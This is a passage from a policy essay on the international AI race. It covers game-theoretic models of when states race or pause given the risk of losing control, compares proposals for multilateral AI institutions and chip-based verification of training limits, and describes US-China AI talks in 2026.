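- Losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* measures the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
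- A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure that the researchers base on expert surveys. This is worth −*C* to both states.
- A winner that paused always keeps control.

Racing increases a state's chance of winning. Two equal states have a 50 per cent chance each if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent in the researchers' main example. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* the 85 per cent chance that a racing winner keeps control, and *B* a measure of how much racing helps, which is 1.5 here. The state prefers to pause

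- when its rival pauses, if *C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − *e*⁻ᴮ) ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1
- when its rival races, if *C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *P*)(*e*ᴮ − 1) ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A *C* of 1.6 means that the difference in value between losing the race and a catastrophe is 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing. Below 1.6, both states race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds, each state wants to do what the other does, as in the trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

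The same formulas show what happens if one state is so far ahead that it would have a 90 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Both race | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
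| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues find that restraint becomes easier if winning matters less. With *W* at 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Restraint also becomes easier if the states are less certain that a sprint would succeed. With twice as much uncertainty in a winner-takes-all race, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model omits war, and including it would make racing look worse. But it strongly favors pausing by assuming that a state that pauses can still win and that its AI would then be perfectly safe. These assumptions fit careful development better than a lasting ban. If a pause left even a small risk of losing control, the case for it would be weaker. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

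A government's values largely determine *C*. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to Katzke and Futerman. Compton's view implies a very high *C*. A leader who thinks Chinese domination is almost as bad as extinction would set *C* close to zero and race.

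Roussel and colleagues believe the downside governments see is growing, and cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. This is better evidence about scientists and voters than about the officials who would make the decision. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

Other modellers have moved beyond the plain prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the money that states earn from AI along the way and their beliefs about its costs and timing. Roussel and colleagues credit the paper with bringing both games into one model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation becomes possible once his model includes risks such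 as misuse and misalignment. These results show that racing need not be the rational choice, though they can't show which payoffs real governments have.

### The case for racing anyway

People who favour a race have two good replies. One is that a state can't tell whether its rival is holding back, so even in a trust dilemma it may race out of fear. Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", a claim that *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes and disputes. He thought that governments alarmed enough to care about safety would also see that a state that fell a few months behind might never catch up.

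Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous new data centres, which satellites can see. They accept that arms control usually fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal other military secrets. But they think superintelligence could be an exception, since a project to build it would be separate from ordinary AI and the rest of the economy.

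This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. American companies have since bought chips for their ordinary business on the scale of a national project. A government could begin a superintelligence project by reassigning those chips, and satellite images would show nothing new. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a note that control would be harder if developers could train across many sites or needed much less computing power. So advocates of racing are right that watching for construction is not enough, and a treaty would need some way to check what existing chips are being used for.

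Supporters of racing also reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that a country with a clear lead has time to slow down for safety. Roussel and colleagues' formulas partly support this, because the leader in the table pauses even when the loss from a catastrophe is only 1.2, a level at which equal states would both race. But the leader's pause raises its rival's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, so the rival races. The leader's own AI is then safe, but a third of the time the winner is a rival that has cut corners on safety.

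Racing might also shorten a dangerous period of uncertainty. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes conflicting views on whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, getting through it quickly has some appeal, though a state that hurries also has less time to learn whether it can control what it is building.

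The size of the lead creates a problem for both arguments. A short lead gives researchers little time, and theft could erase it. A long lead is better for safety, but if Katzke and Futerman are right, it is also more likely to provoke an attack, because a rival with less hope of winning has more reason to fight. The safest lead would be one that the rival didn't see as a bid for dominance, but that is hard to achieve through a national project whose declared purpose is to win.

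The United States may not need a race to get such a lead. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the gap that Luong found between the largest American and Chinese training runs equals about two and a half years of growth, although DeepSeek's success suggests that the lead in ability is much shorter. If a lead is valuable because it allows a pause, American officials could ask companies to pause for part of their current lead before asking taxpayers to fund a larger one.

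## How national projects differ from multilateral institutions

States that don't trust one another enough to pause separately could try to share control of advanced AI, which would require a multilateral institution, a body that several states found and govern under an agreement. Proposals for one borrow famous names as often as the national proposals do. The names are just as uninformative, so it is more useful to ask what each institution would do. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage uses "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva, for an effort to develop AI "in the global interest", while others use it for a laboratory that would help Europe catch up with American companies.

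### Five designs

A shared laboratory would interfere least with other countries, because those outside it could carry on as before. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European one that would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable and then scale up the most promising methods. European Union countries and their closest neighbours would join first, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Representatives of the members would have final control, and two independent expert boards would advise them. The laboratory would license its technology, so it would presumably own at least some of what it built.

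The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, an amount that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend in under three weeks. The Centre for Future Generations replies that DeepSeek succeeded with modest resources, so the richest developer need not win. That is a fair answer for research on reliability, but the laboratory is also meant to be able to work on the world's most advanced systems one day. The EU's current initiatives are much less ambitious, and Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that they fall well short of a real CERN for AI.

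Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory that would replace all others. Any state could join, ideally with the United States and China among the first. The consortium would keep its models at a highly secure site, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both countries. It would start with models about as capable as existing ones and make them more capable only after proving them safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

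MAGIC's members would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. They would also stop exporting AI chips to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, a large gap because someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough to build on. They also leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

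Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his proposed International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would set safety and security standards, check that developers met them, and help other countries benefit from AI. It would not build AI itself, and companies would keep their models. A separate agreement would deny the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield expects the members to be mostly American allies, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at chip controls, and fear of espionage. But without China as a member, the agency could not reassure Americans about the rival they fear most.

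Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a commercial precedent suits AGI better than the atomic bomb or a physics laboratory, because people will use AGI mainly for commerce. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites, and its members held shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note, turns the idea into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

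The new organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them. Countries that agreed not to train above 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's permission would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would cut other countries out of all AI-related trade.

Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and all countries in good standing 10 per cent between them. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

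The second condition, the other founders' agreement, matters because the United States could reach two-thirds by itself. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all the shares on sale, and only states' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. Only the other founders could then restrain it, yet the draft treaty omits this condition. Forethought also suggests physical checks. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These checks would help, but half of the computers would be on American soil, where the government could try to disconnect the switches.

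The fifth design is an agreement to hold off building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China form a council that other powerful states could join later. Members would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise training between 10²² and 10²⁴, but people could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had spent many years successfully solving alignment problems. Holdouts would face export controls, sanctions and perhaps attempts to disrupt their projects.

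Scher and colleagues want so many countries to join because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, but they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower could reasonably reject that trade-off.

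| Proposal | Who joins | Who owns the models | Who decides | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis's grants | American researchers who win funding | Left open | Expert panels | Nothing |
| Hammond's project | The US government and leading American AI companies | The government owns what it trains, the rest left open | A civilian agency | Other American companies may not do high-risk training |
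| Aschenbrenner's Project | The US government, the merged companies and close allies | A joint venture, with military uses for the state | The American chain of command | Benefits for countries that don't build their own |
| The US-China Commission's programme | The US government and its contractors | Left open | Left to the executive branch | China is the rival to beat |
| Shared laboratory | European states and trusted partners | Probably the laboratory | Members' representatives | Nothing |
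| MAGIC | Any state | The consortium | Left open | A ban on large training runs, and no chips for countries that refuse |
| Inspectorate | Mostly American allies | The companies | Left open | No advanced chips without compliance |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | The organisation | Votes by share, with 52% for the United States | Benefits for those that comply, no AI trade for the rest |
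| Halt | The United States and China, then others | Nobody builds new frontier models | A council led by the two | Export controls, sanctions and possibly disruption |

Multilateral designs can be as coercive as national projects. A national project only has to develop advanced AI faster than other countries do, whereas a joint monopoly or a halt has to stop them from developing it. All the multilateral designs except the shared laboratory would therefore put heavy pressure on states that had no part in writing the rules.

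### Mixed cases

Hammond wanted domestic rules before any international agency. Belfield's path begins similarly, with developers notifying their own government before a large training run. Under Hammond's version, however, the next step of international inspection would be difficult. If the riskiest American training took place at top-secret government sites, foreign inspectors would want access to the sites the US government was least willing to open.

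Aschenbrenner imagined two circles of countries around his Project. In the inner circle, democratic allies such as Britain would help build superintelligence, as Britain had helped build the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Countries in the outer circle, which could include non-democracies, would get peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence against them. In return, they would give up building their own. This is quite close to the Intelsat design, except that the allies would have no formal votes.

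The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent for an ally. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American atomic secrets, and Britain had to build its own bomb. An ally that joined an AI project on similar terms would lose most of its influence once the project succeeded.

Belfield also describes an American-led partnership with allies and companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. He ranks it against a private project and a national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The national project comes first only for security, and the private one only for feasibility, where the allied project is last. These rankings are his own judgements, and they depend on allies being able to restrain Washington, although he expects the American government to make the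 decisions and only consult its allies. The allies could threaten to withdraw their money, chips and staff, but that threat would be much weaker once a powerful model existed.

Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards chaired the British government's AI taskforce, proposed an "Island" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Researchers could try to build what he called "God-like AI" only inside a highly secure, air-gapped facility. Governments would outlaw every other attempt, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only after someone had proved it safe. Hogarth pointed to CERN as a precedent for intergovernmental research. His facility would resemble Hammond's secure sites but have MAGIC's monopoly. A single superpower could run it just as easily as a group of states, so its governance would matter more than its physical security.

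### From the Baruch Plan to the atomic energy agency

The case for an exclusive laboratory is older than AI. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the panel, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. They concluded that inspection alone would fail because, if countries could legally enrich uranium for power stations, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with it.

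The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to individual countries. Having a national enrichment plant would itself break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not need to guess at its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

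President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet Union proposed instead to ban and destroy the bombs first and deal with controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

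Baruch's terms made it easy for the Soviet Union to refuse, since without a veto it could expect to be outvoted by the United States and its friends. But Stalin might well have rejected the original plan too. He was building his own bomb, and either version would have opened Soviet industry to foreigners while only the Americans knew how to make the weapon. China could object to MAGIC on the same grounds, since American companies would bring the best models and keep what they had learned. A halt led by both countries answers part of this objection by giving China an equal role, though China would still know less than the United States.

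The agency that eventually emerged, the IAEA, had a much smaller job. Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield notes that it did not agree on its model for wider inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it began. An AI agency that opened in 2027 and moved at the same speed would be ready for such inspections around 2040.

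The IAEA, to which 178 of the UN's 193 members belong, has become good at accounting for nuclear material that governments declare. It has been much weaker against governments that hide their activities or defy the agency. Iraq hid a bomb programme from the agency's inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, but it can't punish anyone. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers kept their weapons.

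### Checking chips

McGinnis thought a global agreement on AI would be unworkable because researchers could easily continue in secret. The small number of companies in the chip supply chain has made monitoring easier than he expected. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of equipment under nuclear export controls, but only one to three at many steps in making AI chips. Belfield thinks a register of advanced chips could begin with reports from just six companies, and auditors could inspect a random sample to check that chips were where they should be.

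A chip could also help to prove its own location. A trusted computer sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × delay

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler could slow the reply down, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. A chip in Beijing could not answer a computer in Paris as fast as a chip in Brussels could.

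How hard it is to catch a cheat depends mostly on where an agreement sets its limit. MAGIC and the halt set theirs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times lower than the Intelsat design. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, someone who wanted to reach either limit in 100 days would need:

| Limit | H100s needed | Share of the world's 16 million | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 290 | 0.002% | 0.4 megawatts |
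| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 290,000 | 1.8% | 400 megawatts |

Satellites and power companies would detect a new site that drew 400 megawatts. They would probably miss 290 chips, which fit in one room and use about as much electricity as a few hundred homes. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Governments would use sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers, spies and surprise inspections to look for hidden chips. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a few missing servers would not matter much at first.

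Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. This is the more urgent problem now that companies own enough chips for a national project. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips and treats a late answer as a sign of secret training. But a chip might also answer late because it was serving customers. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, since the remote methods are immature. AI companies would dislike that, just as American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets.

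Better algorithms are a bigger threat to an agreement than smuggling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, the sixteen hidden chips could do in about ten weeks what would take them five years today. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments should monitor those.

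Their solution is to restrict the research itself. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that governments could monitor them through interviews, informants and intelligence work. McGinnis's doubts still apply here. Governments could probably verify a limit on the very largest training runs for some years if they let inspectors in. Stopping superintelligence for decades would also require them to stop people from having and sharing good ideas, which inspectors cannot count.

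### Delay, vetoes, leaks and a single laboratory

Critics of multilateral projects expect them to be slow. The F-35 programme, which Belfield takes as his model, is notorious for delays and rising costs. But Intelsat put its first satellite into orbit in April 1965, less than eight months after its founding agreement, largely because an American company managed the system and had already ordered the satellite. A joint project can evidently move fast if one country runs it, but the other members, who joined mainly to restrain that country, then have less power to do so.

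Vetoes cause a similar problem, though their effect depends on what a member can block. Letting a few members block the release of a new model would make the project slower but safer, while letting them block an emergency shutdown would be dangerous. The Intelsat design gets this partly right by requiring broad agreement before a release and giving each founder access to the shutdown switches. One nervous government could then halt the project for poor reasons, but that mistake is easier to reverse than a premature release.

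More members also mean more people who might leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, was perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project. Americans spied for Moscow too, so excluding the British would not have kept the secret. Belfield would put the allied project's computers in the United States under American guard, and he notes that close allies already share highly sensitive intelligence. Such an arrangement might work for a few old allies, but it would be very hard to extend to a consortium in which Chinese and American researchers worked together.

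If there were only one laboratory, nobody else could catch its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of up to ten laboratories. They also note that its safety research could itself be dangerous. If MAGIC learned to get the same ability from a much smaller model, anyone who stole the method could use it to make the largest models far more powerful. These objections apply equally to a single national project. Rival countries would also have strong reasons to sabotage a national project, whereas a country that owned part of a multilateral laboratory would have something to lose by attacking it.

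### Coordination in 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and the public supported it. In September 2026, employees of AI companies asked the industry to "pace the frontier". The White House accord that followed did not ask companies to slow down. As of December 2026, there was no public record of the leading companies agreeing on a common pace, or of any two governments agreeing to limit training.

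The United States and China did agree to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November, according to the White House. The Americans named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

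The announcement gave no opening date for the channel. It also left out which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to reveal, as the Greek site InfoCom pointed out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover accidents that cause serious harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. He sees China as close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to give anything away.

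By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established but the channel as still being set up. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Belfield's inspectorate would also begin with shared testing methods, but among allies. The US-China arrangements don't restrict what either country may build. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963 didn't restrict anything either, though the two signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later.

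The channel will depend on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has started work on the requirement for American companies. Until it finishes, officials in Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American company hasn't reported.
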